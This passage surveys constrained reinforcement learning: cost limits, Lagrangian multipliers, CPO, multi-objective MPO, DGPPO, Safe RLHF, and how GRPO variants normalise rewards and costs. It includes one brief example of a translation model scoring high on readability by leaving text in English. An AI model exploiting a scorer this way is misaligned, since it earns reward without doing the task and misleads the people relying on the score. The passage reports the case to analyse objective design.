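Only Walker2d had the same winner at both cost limits. At a limit of 25, PID won five tasks and dual ascent two. At the other limit (10 for navigation and 400 for velocity), dual ascent won five, fixed λ* two and PID one. Testing at only one limit would therefore have favored either PID or dual ascent, depending on the limit chosen.

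Some of these wins are too narrow to mean much. PID won Button at a limit of 25 because its average cost was 0.15 below the limit. But its standard deviation across ten seeds was 8.39, which gives the average a standard error of about 2.7. Dual ascent had a slightly higher return but lost because its cost was 1.73 over the limit. On Goal at 25, fixed λ* and dual ascent both exceeded the limit by about 0.5, and fixed λ* would have won if one extra unit of cost had been allowed.

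The average can also be below the limit when some runs are far above it. Fixed λ* won HalfCheetah at 400 with the widely split runs described above, so perhaps three agents in ten exceeded the speed limit for most of the episode. A designer who trains only one agent could get one that breaks the limit this often.

The Ant results are the least stable. At a limit of 25, fixed λ* had an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so at least some runs must have ended far below zero. When the limit was loosened to 400, return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 under dual ascent and from 3,332 to 2,204 under PID, where the standard deviation reached 4,392. Loosening the limit should never lower the best achievable return, because any policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. But training at the looser limit ended with policies that had lower return and higher cost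 than those found at the tighter limit.

Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. On Button, dual ascent's average cost was 26.73, with a standard deviation of 2.30. The average would have to fall by about 6.3 to be two standard deviations below 25. Between the two dual-ascent results, return changes by 0.27 points per unit of cost. At that rate, the stricter limit would lower return from 5.59 to about 3.9. A similar margin would lower return much less on Walker2d, where return hardly changes between limits of 5 and 20.

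### One setting for PID control

The comparison tested PID control with only one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, so it provides little evidence of how good PID control can be. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe the setting as the most common one in practice.

With gains this small, the controller reacts slowly. The proportional term, which is supposed to damp oscillation, adds only 0.01 to λ for an excess cost of 100. The method was therefore close to dual ascent with a very small step size.

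This may be why PID failed on Goal at a limit of 10. Its average cost was 27.47, about 17 over the limit, and at that excess λ rises by about 0.0017 per update. λ started at 1, and λ* for this task was 4.67. The run had 1,750 updates, one per epoch, so raising λ by 1 at that rate would take about a third of the run. The return of 22.34 was close to what the agents earned at a limit of 25, which is consistent with λ still being too low when training ended.

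Stooke and colleagues added terms to dual ascent. A test of whether those terms help on these eight tasks would need the gains on those terms to be large enough to have an effect.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2025 version was more favourable to learned multipliers. It covered only the navigation tasks, at a limit of 25, and reported that dual ascent matched the performance of fixed λ* on Circle and Goal and exceeded it on Button and Push. It attributed the improvement to the very different paths that training takes when λ changes. The revised version concludes that the best method depends on the task and the limit.

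The two versions also used different settings. In the first, λ started at 0.001, PPO used batches of 64 samples, and each task had its own list of λ values, up to 2 for Circle and 8 for Button. In the revision, λ started at 1, batches had 1,024 samples, and every task had the same 25 λ values. Differences in their results may therefore come from the settings as well as the extra tasks.

In theory, no feasible policy can earn a higher return than the solution at the true λ*. If dual ascent did better, training with a fixed λ may have failed to find that solution, or the chosen λ may not have been quite λ*. The two methods may also have ended at different costs, which would make their returns hard to compare.

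In the revised Button results at a limit of 25, dual ascent had a return of 5.59 and fixed λ* had 3.79, but dual ascent's cost was almost twice as high. Mixing the policies that dual ascent found at limits of 10 and 25 to match the fixed agent's cost of 14.11 would give a return of about 2.2, so fixed λ* did better by this comparison. The standard deviations of the returns are close to 1, so the advantage is uncertain, but the lower return at a limit of 25 is not evidence that fixing λ made the agent learn worse.

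### Recommended limits

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at more than one limit, with at least one where the measured frontier is steep and one where it is flatter:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

These limits are for comparing algorithms, not for deciding what is safe. A limit of 400 lets a robot speed for 40% of a full episode, which few designers would accept. The usual limit of 25 isn't recommended for any task, and the study's comparison covered only five of the 17 recommended combinations: Push at 10 and the four velocity tasks at 400. Anyone who adopts the others will have to train new baselines.

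The selection rule is also hard to apply to Button, because Button's frontier has no clearly steep or flat part. Two limits are still useful there for testing whether a method can reach different costs on demand.

### Single-limit comparisons

Many comparisons published in 2026 still use one limit. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark designed for fast training, counts how often each algorithm has the highest reward with a cost below 25. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a limit of 25 on velocity tasks, with five seeds. It searches over settings and keeps the one with the highest return among those that satisfy a slightly relaxed limit. Because λ* changes so much between limits, settings selected for a limit of 25 may not suit 5 or 400.

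Using the same limit doesn't remove the need to tune for each kind of task. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a limit of 25 for nearly all the baselines, but for soft actor-critic it sets the learning rate of the multiplier λ to 0.0001 on the velocity and Circle tasks and 0.00001 on the Goal tasks. The tenfold difference doesn't mean that λ moved ten times faster, because one group updates λ once per episode and the other at every gradient step.

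Some papers test several limits, but only for their own new method. *CSPO* (2026) trains its algorithm at several limits and reports stable behaviour across them. This shows that the method can adapt to a limit, but not whether its ranking against competing methods would change, which would require testing them at the same limits. For its main results, the paper also adjusts how strongly the agent returns to safety, setting the parameter that controls this to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation.

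Very tight cost limits can make methods hard to compare by return, but their costs can still differ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* sets limits by task, from 5 for velocity tasks to 40 for Button, and also tries 20 everywhere. It reports that the uniform limit brought returns on Push and Button close to zero for all methods and made the methods indistinguishable. But on Push, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 19.82, while a method that learned costs from preferences reached 28.21 at almost the same return. A tight limit can therefore show which methods stay safe when little reward is available, and a looser one can then be used to compare their returns.

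Research on offline safe reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from recorded data, has a longer history of testing at several cost limits. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests every method at three limits with three seeds each. It divides each cost by its limit, averages the results over the three limits and calls an agent safe if the average is below 1. This average can hide a serious violation. An agent whose cost is half the limit in two cases and 1.9 times the limit in the third averages 0.97, so it counts as safe. Reporting results separately for each limit, as Spoor and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

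Testing extra limits takes more computing time for some methods than for others. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy per dataset and gives it the limit as an input, so it can test new limits without retraining. Methods whose training depends on the limit need a separate model for each one. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues report, adding one limit for one method on all eight tasks, with ten seeds, would take about 1,840 core-hours. That is about 3% of the study's total computing time, most of which went on the sweep over fixed λ.

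## Limiting how far each objective moves the policy

A penalty coefficient converts cost into units of reward. Some algorithms use no such coefficient and instead limit how far each update may move the policy. They measure this change by KL divergence, which compares action probabilities and so has no units of reward or cost. If an agent picks two actions equally often and then shifts to 57% and 43%, the KL divergence is about 0.01, regardless of the actions' rewards and costs.

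### CPO's local problem

CPO, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues compared with fixed penalties in Ant-Circle, puts one such limit on the whole update. After each batch of episodes, it solves a small approximate problem:

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Here x is the change in the policy network's parameters. The reward gradient is g, so gᵀx predicts the gain in reward return. The cost gradient is b, and c is J_C − d, so c + bᵀx predicts how far the new policy will exceed its cost limit. The matrix H converts a change in parameters into a KL divergence, which the last condition keeps at or below δ. The changes that satisfy this condition form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 on every task.

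Multiplying all rewards by ρ turns gᵀx into ρgᵀx, which is highest at the same x. Multiplying all costs and the limit by κ turns the cost condition into κ(c + bᵀx) ≤ 0, which allows the same values of x. The KL condition contains neither reward nor cost. The solution therefore stays the same, and the designer doesn't have to change δ.

A multiplier still appears in the solution, which has the form

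x = (1/z) H⁻¹(g − λb)

where z sets the length of the step. CPO computes λ from scratch at every update. As an example, take a policy with two parameters, let H be the identity matrix and set δ to 0.5, so that x can have a length of at most 1. Cost is 0.6 below its limit.

| Change of units | g | b | c | λ | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 1.75 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| rewards × 10 | (30, 40) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 17.5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
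| costs and limit × 10 | (3, 4) | (0, 10) | −6 | 0.175 | (0.8, 0.6) |

Following the reward alone would give x = (0.6, 0.8) and raise cost by 0.8, but the limit allows only 0.6 more. CPO turns the step just enough that cost rises by 0.6. λ changes with the units exactly as λ* does, but no step size or starting value has to change.

Dual ascent has to change λ gradually, so λ can lag behind when the right value changes faster. In Ant-Circle, an agent trained with dual ascent stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350. Its cost then spiked because λ could not rise quickly enough. Achiam and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. In the same experiments, CPO kept cost close to the limit, and on the two point-robot tasks it followed the limit almost exactly.

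### Errors in the local approximation

CPO's solution stays the same when b and c are multiplied by the same factor, but an error in b alone changes it. Suppose cost in the example is 0.6 above the limit, so the correct step is (0.8, −0.6). If the estimate of b is twice its true size, a change of −0.3 in the second parameter appears to be enough. CPO then takes the step (0.95, −0.3), which removes only half of the excess.

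Achiam and colleagues ran into this error on the more complex robots, where their usual way of estimating cost advantages greatly overstated the cost gradient and CPO took unsafe steps. They corrected it by lowering a setting that controls how far into the future the estimate extends before it relies on the critic. They used 0.5 for the four-legged and humanoid robots and 1 for the point robot.

Achiam and colleagues added a predicted probability of danger to the cost, and the weight on that probability also has units of cost. The weight was 1 on three of the four tasks where they used it, with cost limits of 5 or 10. On the fourth, Ant-Gather, the weight was 0.01 and the cost limit was 0.2. If costs and the limit grow tenfold, the weight has to grow tenfold too. The complete training procedure was therefore not scale-invariant, even though CPO's local problem is.

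When cost is too far over the limit, no step inside the trust region can bring it back, and the local problem has no solution. CPO then takes a recovery step, which lowers cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores reward:

x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b

This step doesn't depend on the units either, because any factor in b cancels. In the example, CPO switches to recovery when cost is more than 1 over the limit. For either kind of step, a line search then shortens x if the batch's estimates show that x would break one of the conditions.

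Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact solution of the problem behind this approximation exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) × γ × e / (1 − γ)²

where e is the largest average cost advantage that the new policy has in any state. With their δ of 0.01 and γ of 0.995, this is about 5,600 times e. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted cost return can't exceed 200 anyway. With a limit of 10, the guarantee is therefore empty once e passes about 0.034.

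### CPO against Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym

In the Safety Gym tests by Ray and colleagues, how far CPO exceeded the cost limit depended on the robot. The fairest comparison is with TRPO-Lagrangian, which has the same kind of trust region but learns its multiplier. These are the results by robot, as a share of unconstrained PPO's:

| Robot | Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
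| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Point | CPO | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Car | CPO | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Doggo | CPO | 0.552 | 1.065 |

On Doggo, the robot with the most joints, CPO exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did and earned about half the return. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that these tasks are harder than the ones CPO had been tested on before.

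The Lagrangian methods also have approximation errors, but they probably handle them better because λ accumulates past excesses. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and each update raises cost by 5 more than the algorithm predicts. A CPO update that is predicted to bring cost to 25 brings it to 30 instead. The next update is predicted to reduce cost by 5, but the same error cancels the reduction and cost stays at 30. With dual ascent, λ keeps rising for as long as the measured cost is 30, so it eventually corrects a constant error of any size. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update, which avoids tuning a step size for it but also discards the record of past errors.

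The comparison doesn't fully test the 2017 algorithm, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of danger. In the 2017 experiments, that predictor made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error, though CPO came close to its cost limits without it. The comparison does show that an update that doesn't depend on units can still break the cost limit. Achiam later wrote that Safety Gym had revealed CPO's limitations and prompted a change of direction, which led to the PID Lagrangian work.

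### A separate KL limit for each objective

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains an agent on several rewards at once, usually by maximising a weighted sum. The weights have the same problem with units as a penalty coefficient. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, replaced the weights with KL limits. Their algorithm, multi-objective MPO, extends an existing method called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation. Each update has three steps:

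1. A separate critic for each objective k estimates Q_k, the return on that objective after each action.
2. For each objective, the algorithm finds new action probabilities, q_k, that raise the average Q_k as much as possible within a KL distance ε_k of the current policy.
3. The policy network learns to match all the q_k together, under a further KL limit on its total change.

Step 2 has an exact solution:

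q_k ∝ current probability × e^(Q_k / T_k)

T_k is called the temperature. A high temperature keeps q_k close to the current policy, and a low one favours the best actions strongly. The algorithm chooses the T that minimises

T × ε_k + T × average over states of log(average over actions of e^(Q_k / T))

Multiplying every Q_k and T by 100 multiplies the whole expression by 100. So if every Q_k is 100 times larger, the best temperature is also 100 times higher, and Q_k / T_k and q_k do not change.

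Suppose a robot currently turns left or right with equal probability. Turning left scores 1 point higher on speed, and turning right scores 1 point higher on saving energy. Each objective has a KL limit of 0.01.

| Objective | Advantage of left over right | Temperature | Proposed probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed | 1 | 3.5 | 57% |
| energy | −1 | 3.5 | 43% |
| speed × 100 | 100 | 352 | 57% |

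The network averages the two proposals and stays at 50% both before and after the change of units. A weighted sum with equal weights gives a tie before the change, but afterwards turning left scores 99 points higher, so the robot learns always to turn left.

Unequal limits can have a large effect. If the designer lowers the energy limit to 0.0025, energy's proposal moves from 43% to 46%, and the average rises to 51.8%. The gap persists at later updates, so the robot eventually turns left more than 99% of the time. A designer therefore can't use the ratio of the limits to work out how the final policy will trade one objective against the other.

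A fixed KL limit also discards the size of the differences between actions. The speed objective moves the policy equally far whether left is better by 1 point or by 0.001. Within one objective, the policy still shifts more in states where the choice of action matters more, because the temperature is the same in every state and the limit applies to the average across states. But if a safe agent hardly ever incurs cost, the remaining differences in its predicted cost may be mostly critic error. The temperature then falls until that error moves the policy by the full ε_k. Gradient balancing has a similar weakness when the cost gradient is close to zero.

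### Results against weighted sums

Abdolmaleki and colleagues first tested the method on a single choice between three actions, with two objectives. They multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20. The weighted-sum agent then chose the best action for that objective even when the weights were equal or favoured the second objective. The policies from multi-objective MPO did not change.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues next trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy, trying many weights for weighted sums and many KL limits for multi-objective MPO. They scored each method by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of the return plane that its policies cover, measured from a poor result chosen as the reference point. With the original energy penalty, the area was 5.0 million for weighted sums and 5.9 million for multi-objective MPO. They then multiplied the penalty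 by 10 and moved the reference point to match, so the area for an unaffected method should grow about tenfold. It grew to 69 million for multi-objective MPO but only to 26 million for weighted sums, which no longer produced fast runners.

Much of the benefit came from using separate critics. The weighted-sum method's area was only 2.2 million when it used a single critic for the combined reward, as RCPO does.

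The KL limits helped less where scales were already similar. They tied with the weighted sums on lifting and turning a peg with a robot hand. On a task of imitating human motion capture, the weighted sums had about 13% more hypervolume. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the extra volume to policies with extreme priorities, and say their own policies looked more natural.

In a treasure-hunting game with ten best compromises, multi-objective MPO found all ten and the weighted sums found eight. But multi-objective MPO was run with 303 combinations of KL limits and the weighted sums with only 101 weights, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues expect that better-chosen weights would find all ten. They also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg with little force. On each objective, one policy from multi-objective MPO did about as well as the better weighted-sum policy. Each setting had only one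 training run, so this is weak evidence.

### From a preference to a cost limit

ε_k says how strongly an objective should influence each update, not what level the objective should reach. If cost is one of the objectives, it keeps pushing the policy towards lower cost when the agent is already far below its limit. When cost is over the limit, it pushes no harder than before.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues see the absence of limits as an advantage, because a designer may not know in advance how much motor effort a task needs. Ray and colleagues favor limits for safety. They argue that reducing a safety cost past a certain point usually makes no useful difference, and that a constraint can specify this point, while multi-objective learning has no standard way to do so.

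A designer could combine the two by raising the cost objective's ε_k when cost is over the limit and lowering it when cost is under. This rule would still need a step size, but in units of 1/cost rather than the reward/cost² that dual ascent needs. Dividing the excess cost by a nonzero limit would remove the cost units too, as with the PID controller. The speed and energy example suggests that the steps would need to be small, because a modest difference between the ε_k values eventually moved the policy almost all the way toward one objective.

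### Priority-constrained descent

Priority-constrained descent treats one objective as primary and requires some progress on the others at every update. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, developed it for shrinking neural networks, with accuracy as the primary objective. They divide each objective's gradient by a running average of its length. They then choose the update that stays closest to the primary gradient while making at least a fraction τ of the greatest normalised progress on each secondary objective.

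Suppose there is one secondary objective and both gradients have length 1, and let k be the cosine of the angle between them. If k is at least τ, the algorithm follows the primary gradient. Otherwise, it adds τ − k times the secondary gradient to the primary gradient. With k = −0.5 and τ = 0.1, it adds 0.6 times the secondary gradient, and the update makes 70% as much progress on the primary objective as the primary gradient alone would.

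Varam and AlHajri prove that multiplying any objective by a positive constant leaves the update's direction unchanged, except for the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A slightly different normalisation makes the result exact. In a test problem, they multiplied the secondary objective by factors from 0.0001 to 1,000,000. Across these factors, the objective's final value in its original units varied by 0.0075 with their algorithm, but ranged from 18.5 to almost 0 with a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't cover the update's length, which the algorithm sets to that of the original primary gradient. Varam and AlHajri also do not prove that training converges.

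Varam and AlHajri's network experiments show that a badly scaled weight can easily make a method look worse than it is. When 90% of an image classifier's parameters were removed, accuracy was 70.9% with priority-constrained descent and 27.3% with a weighted sum. But the smallest weight in that comparison was 100 to 10,000 times larger than the values that work best. In a second study, they searched the weights on a logarithmic scale and added other tuned methods. At high compression, priority-constrained descent was better in 28 of 47 comparisons, worse than the tuned weighted sum in one, and within noise of the alternative in the other 18.

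Normalisation made one setting easier to reuse. With τ = 0.01, four combinations of network and data set kept 98.5% to 99.6% of their original accuracy. An earlier version of the method, which uses raw gradients, kept 74% to 88% with its own setting also at 0.01.

The method can't enforce a cost limit as it stands. For the robot whose only parameter is its speed, with cost equal to speed, the reward and cost gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Any τ above zero therefore makes the robot slow down at every update until it stops, whatever the limit. With τ at zero, it keeps its starting speed. Varam and AlHajri acknowledge that the updates may not settle when objectives truly conflict, and they intend the method for secondary objectives that a network can satisfy with little loss of accuracy. CPO avoids the problem because the progress it requires on cost depends on how far cost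 is from the limit.

### Choosing between reward and safety state by state

*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, a method for teams of robots. For each action, DGPPO uses either reward or safety to determine the update, and it sets no KL limit per objective. It is designed to avoid every violation, not to keep an average cost below a limit.

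A network learns V, the worst safety violation that a robot will meet if it follows the current policy. Negative values mean that the robot stays safe. An action passes the safety test if

V(next state) ≤ (1 − a) × V(current state)

With a = 0.3 and V = −1, the next value must be −0.7 or lower, so the safety margin can shrink by at most 30% in one step. If the action meets this condition, training uses its reward advantage. Otherwise, training ignores the reward and discourages the action in proportion to the size of the violation, multiplied by a weight ν.

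Multiplying every safety measurement by 10 changes both sides of the test equally, so the same actions pass. The setting a has no units, and values from 0.075 to 0.6 gave similar results in one environment. But the weight ν does have units, because it multiplies the size of the safety failure and the result enters the same policy update as the reward advantages. Zhang and colleagues start ν at 1 and double it after 50% and 75% of training. The robots were less safe when ν stayed at 1 throughout, and they learned the task more slowly when it was 4 or 8.

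With one set of hyperparameters, DGPPO kept close to 100% of robots safe in seven environments from three simulators. It also performed the task best among the methods that were about as safe. The baselines included fixed penalties of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 and several learned multipliers. These baselines tended to favour either safety or the task, depending on the setting, and the same setting gave different results in different environments.

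The multiplier baselines were at a disadvantage because the official code updates λ with a step size of 0.0000001, which leaves it nearly fixed. Zhang and colleagues also tried 0.1, the smallest step size at which the agents didn't ignore the constraints, but it produced large spikes in training. DGPPO worked with one schedule for ν across these seven environments, but they did not test it with rescaled rewards or safety measurements. The formula gives no reason to expect the same schedule to work if safety measurements were 100 times larger.

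## Normalising rewards and costs when training language and driving models

In robot tasks, rewards and costs often measure physical things, such as distance in metres or the number of collisions. A language model usually gets its reward from a checking program or from another model trained on human judgements, and the size of that score may mean nothing outside the scorer. Training programs therefore often standardise scores. If there is also a cost, a program can subtract the weighted cost from the reward and then standardise the result, or it can standardise the reward and cost separately and then subtract the weighted cost. The order changes the effect of the weight λ, and papers from 2025 and 2026 give opposite advice about which order to use.

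### A learned multiplier for a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a network called the reward model learns to score the preferred responses higher, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost limit and a learned λ. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model then learned from the helpfulness judgements and a cost model from the harmlessness judgements.

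Both models score responses in log-odds. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will find it more helpful 73% of the time. The crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the cost model learned to give safe responses negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs. Zero is therefore a natural limit for the cost of a single response, but a limit of zero on the average cost is less strict because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

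The multiplier follows a variant of dual ascent:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

The product λ(J_C − d) has units of reward, so the step size α has units of 1/reward. Unlike the step size in plain dual ascent, α can stay the same when the units of cost change, but it must be ten times smaller if rewards grow tenfold. The starting λ still has to change with both the reward and cost scales. The drawback is that λ changes slowly when it is small. With α = 0.01 and a cost 3 over the limit, one update raises λ by 3% if λ is 1, but by only 0.3% if λ is 0.1.

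Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds, and the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop should be attributed to the whole procedure, because each round also brought new human judgements and new reward and cost models, and the later rounds added prompts from researchers who had attacked the model.

The settings also changed between rounds. The cost limit went from 0 to −3, the starting λ from 1 to 0.5 and back to 1, and α from 0.01 to 0.04. From the second round, Dai and colleagues also penalised large scores when training the reward and cost models, which tends to shrink both scales. A cost of −3 may therefore have meant something different in each round.

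Dai and colleagues tested the learned λ more directly by comparing it with fixed coefficients of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Coefficients of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved performance on one aim but worsened it on the other. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the learned λ still did better in GPT-4's evaluations. This may be because the sweep missed the best coefficient, or because changing λ during training helped the model learn.

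Later work has concentrated on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from human feedback without a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that every policy run during training, including those used only to explore, stay within the limits.

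### Scores relative to a group

Safe RLHF uses PPO, which needs critics, and a critic for a language model is often another large network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares responses to the same prompt:

1. The language model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A scorer gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token (word or piece of a word) in that response.
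4. The model changes so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. As in PPO, clipping limits the change.

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO gives them advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 give the same advantages, so GRPO with a single reward is unaffected by the reward's scale.

The division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO multiplies each prompt's expected update by a factor that depends on the model's success rate, p. In a large group the factor is about 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. This can change the direction of the total update across prompts, though not the direction of any single prompt's update.

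### Several rewards in one group

When a task has several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest standard deviation then has the most influence on the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, then has no effect.

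They tested both orders on translation from English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Training a Llama model with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model scored 0.99 for readability by leaving the text in English, which avoided difficult Japanese words. Training with MO-GRPO instead gave scores of 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate judge model preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO's.

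GRPO had nevertheless optimised the objective it was given. Its two scores add up to 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO, and its total was also higher with the other two models that Ichihara and colleagues trained for Japanese. The problem was the objective, which weighted a point of readability the same as a point of accuracy by default rather than by deliberate choice.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward first, then standardise the total over the whole batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. They mainly argue that GRPO discards information. For a group of two responses, GRPO gives the same advantages for total rewards of 0 and 1 as for totals of 0 and 2, although a total of 2 means that the response met both aims. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves a related result, that GRPO can't distinguish two sets of rewards with the same weighted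 sum.

Whether that is a fault depends on the weights. For example, suppose a group of four responses is scored on two equally weighted aims. One response meets only the accuracy aim, two meet only the format aim, and one meets neither. GRPO gives the same advantage to all three responses that meet one aim. Before its batch step, GDPO gives 0.73 to the accurate response and 0.42 to each well-formatted one, because accuracy is rarer in this group. This difference helps if the designer wants rare successes to count for more, but equal advantages are correct if the designer values the two aims equally.

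Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, where correctness scores range from −3 to 3 and format scores are 0 or 1. These are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, how much each score counts depends on its raw range. The correctness range is six times as wide, and the model never learned the format.

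Their mathematics experiment shows that rescaling can't remove differences in how hard rewards are to learn. A correct answer and a response of at most 4,000 tokens each earned a reward of 1, so the two rewards had the same scale. Length was much easier to learn, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a full length score within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. On a larger model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often responses ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

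*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing each objective's weight during training according to how saturated that objective is. Without this adjustment, the method is the same as GDPO.

### How a shared deviation changes λ

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, brought limits and learned multipliers to GRPO. Let Z_R and Z_C be the standardised reward and cost, and σ_R and σ_C their standard deviations within the group. If the program combines first, it computes S = R − λC and divides by σ_S, the standard deviation of S. The advantage is then

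(σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_C/σ_S) Z_C

The effective weight on the standardised cost is λσ_C/σ_S, and σ_S itself depends on λ. If the program standardises first, the advantage is simply Z_R − λZ_C. Suppose σ_R is 10, σ_C is 0.1, and reward and cost are uncorrelated:

| λ | σ_S | Weights on Z_R and Z_C, combining first | Weights on Z_R and Z_C, standardising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.00 and 0.01 | 1 and 1 |
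| 100 | 14.1 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 100 |
| 1,000 | 100.5 | 0.10 and 1.00 | 1 and 1,000 |

At λ = 1, the cost has a hundredth of the reward's influence if the program combines the two before standardising, and equal influence if it standardises each one first. When the program combines first, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the weight on cost by only 41% but cuts the weight on reward by 86%. Girgis and colleagues call this coupling, because changing one multiplier alters the size of every term. Their theorem gives the formula for any number of costs.

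Within a single group, coupling changes the length of the update but not its direction. This is because the ratio of the two weights, λσ_C/σ_R, doesn't contain σ_S and is the same as for raw rewards and costs. When the program adds up the updates from many groups, the direction of the total can change because each group has its own σ_S.

Girgis and colleagues also give the reward a weight, λ_R, and make all the weights sum to 1. In a group where every output has the same cost, S varies only with λ_R times the reward. Dividing by the deviation cancels λ_R, so training on that group pushes for reward at full strength even if λ_R is close to zero. In a group where every output has the same reward and only one cost varies, that cost's multiplier λ cancels in the same way, so a tiny multiplier penalises the cost as heavily as a large one.

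Combining reward and cost before standardising them causes a further problem near λ*. In the earlier example, policy A has return 10 and cost 0, policy B has return 100 and cost 50, and λ* is 1.8. Suppose half the outputs in a group follow each policy. With combining first, B's advantage is 1 for every λ below 1.8 and −1 for every λ above it, so training favours B as strongly at λ = 1.79 as at λ = 0. With standardising first, B's advantage is 1 − λ, which passes smoothly through zero at λ = 1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that if the components offset each other, the shared deviation can approach zero, and dividing by it turns noise into large advantages.

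### Limits stated as violation rates

Constrained GRPO uses a cost of 1 if an output violates a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of outputs that violate the rule, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most 1% of outputs to violate it. Girgis and colleagues took this idea from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which also converts limits on discounted sums into rates by dividing them by the largest possible sum.

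A designer can choose such a limit without knowing the reward, and the cost has no units to change. Its spread still varies, because the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 cost is √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the violation rate. This is 0.5 when half the outputs violate the rule and about 0.1 when 1% do, which is the value in the table above. If a program combines the reward and cost before normalising, the cost therefore loses influence as violations become rare, unless λ rises.

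Standardising first has the opposite effect within a group and makes rare violations count for more, as they do in A-Lag. In a group of 16 outputs, a single violation has a standardised cost of 3.9, compared with 1 for each violation when half the outputs violate the rule.

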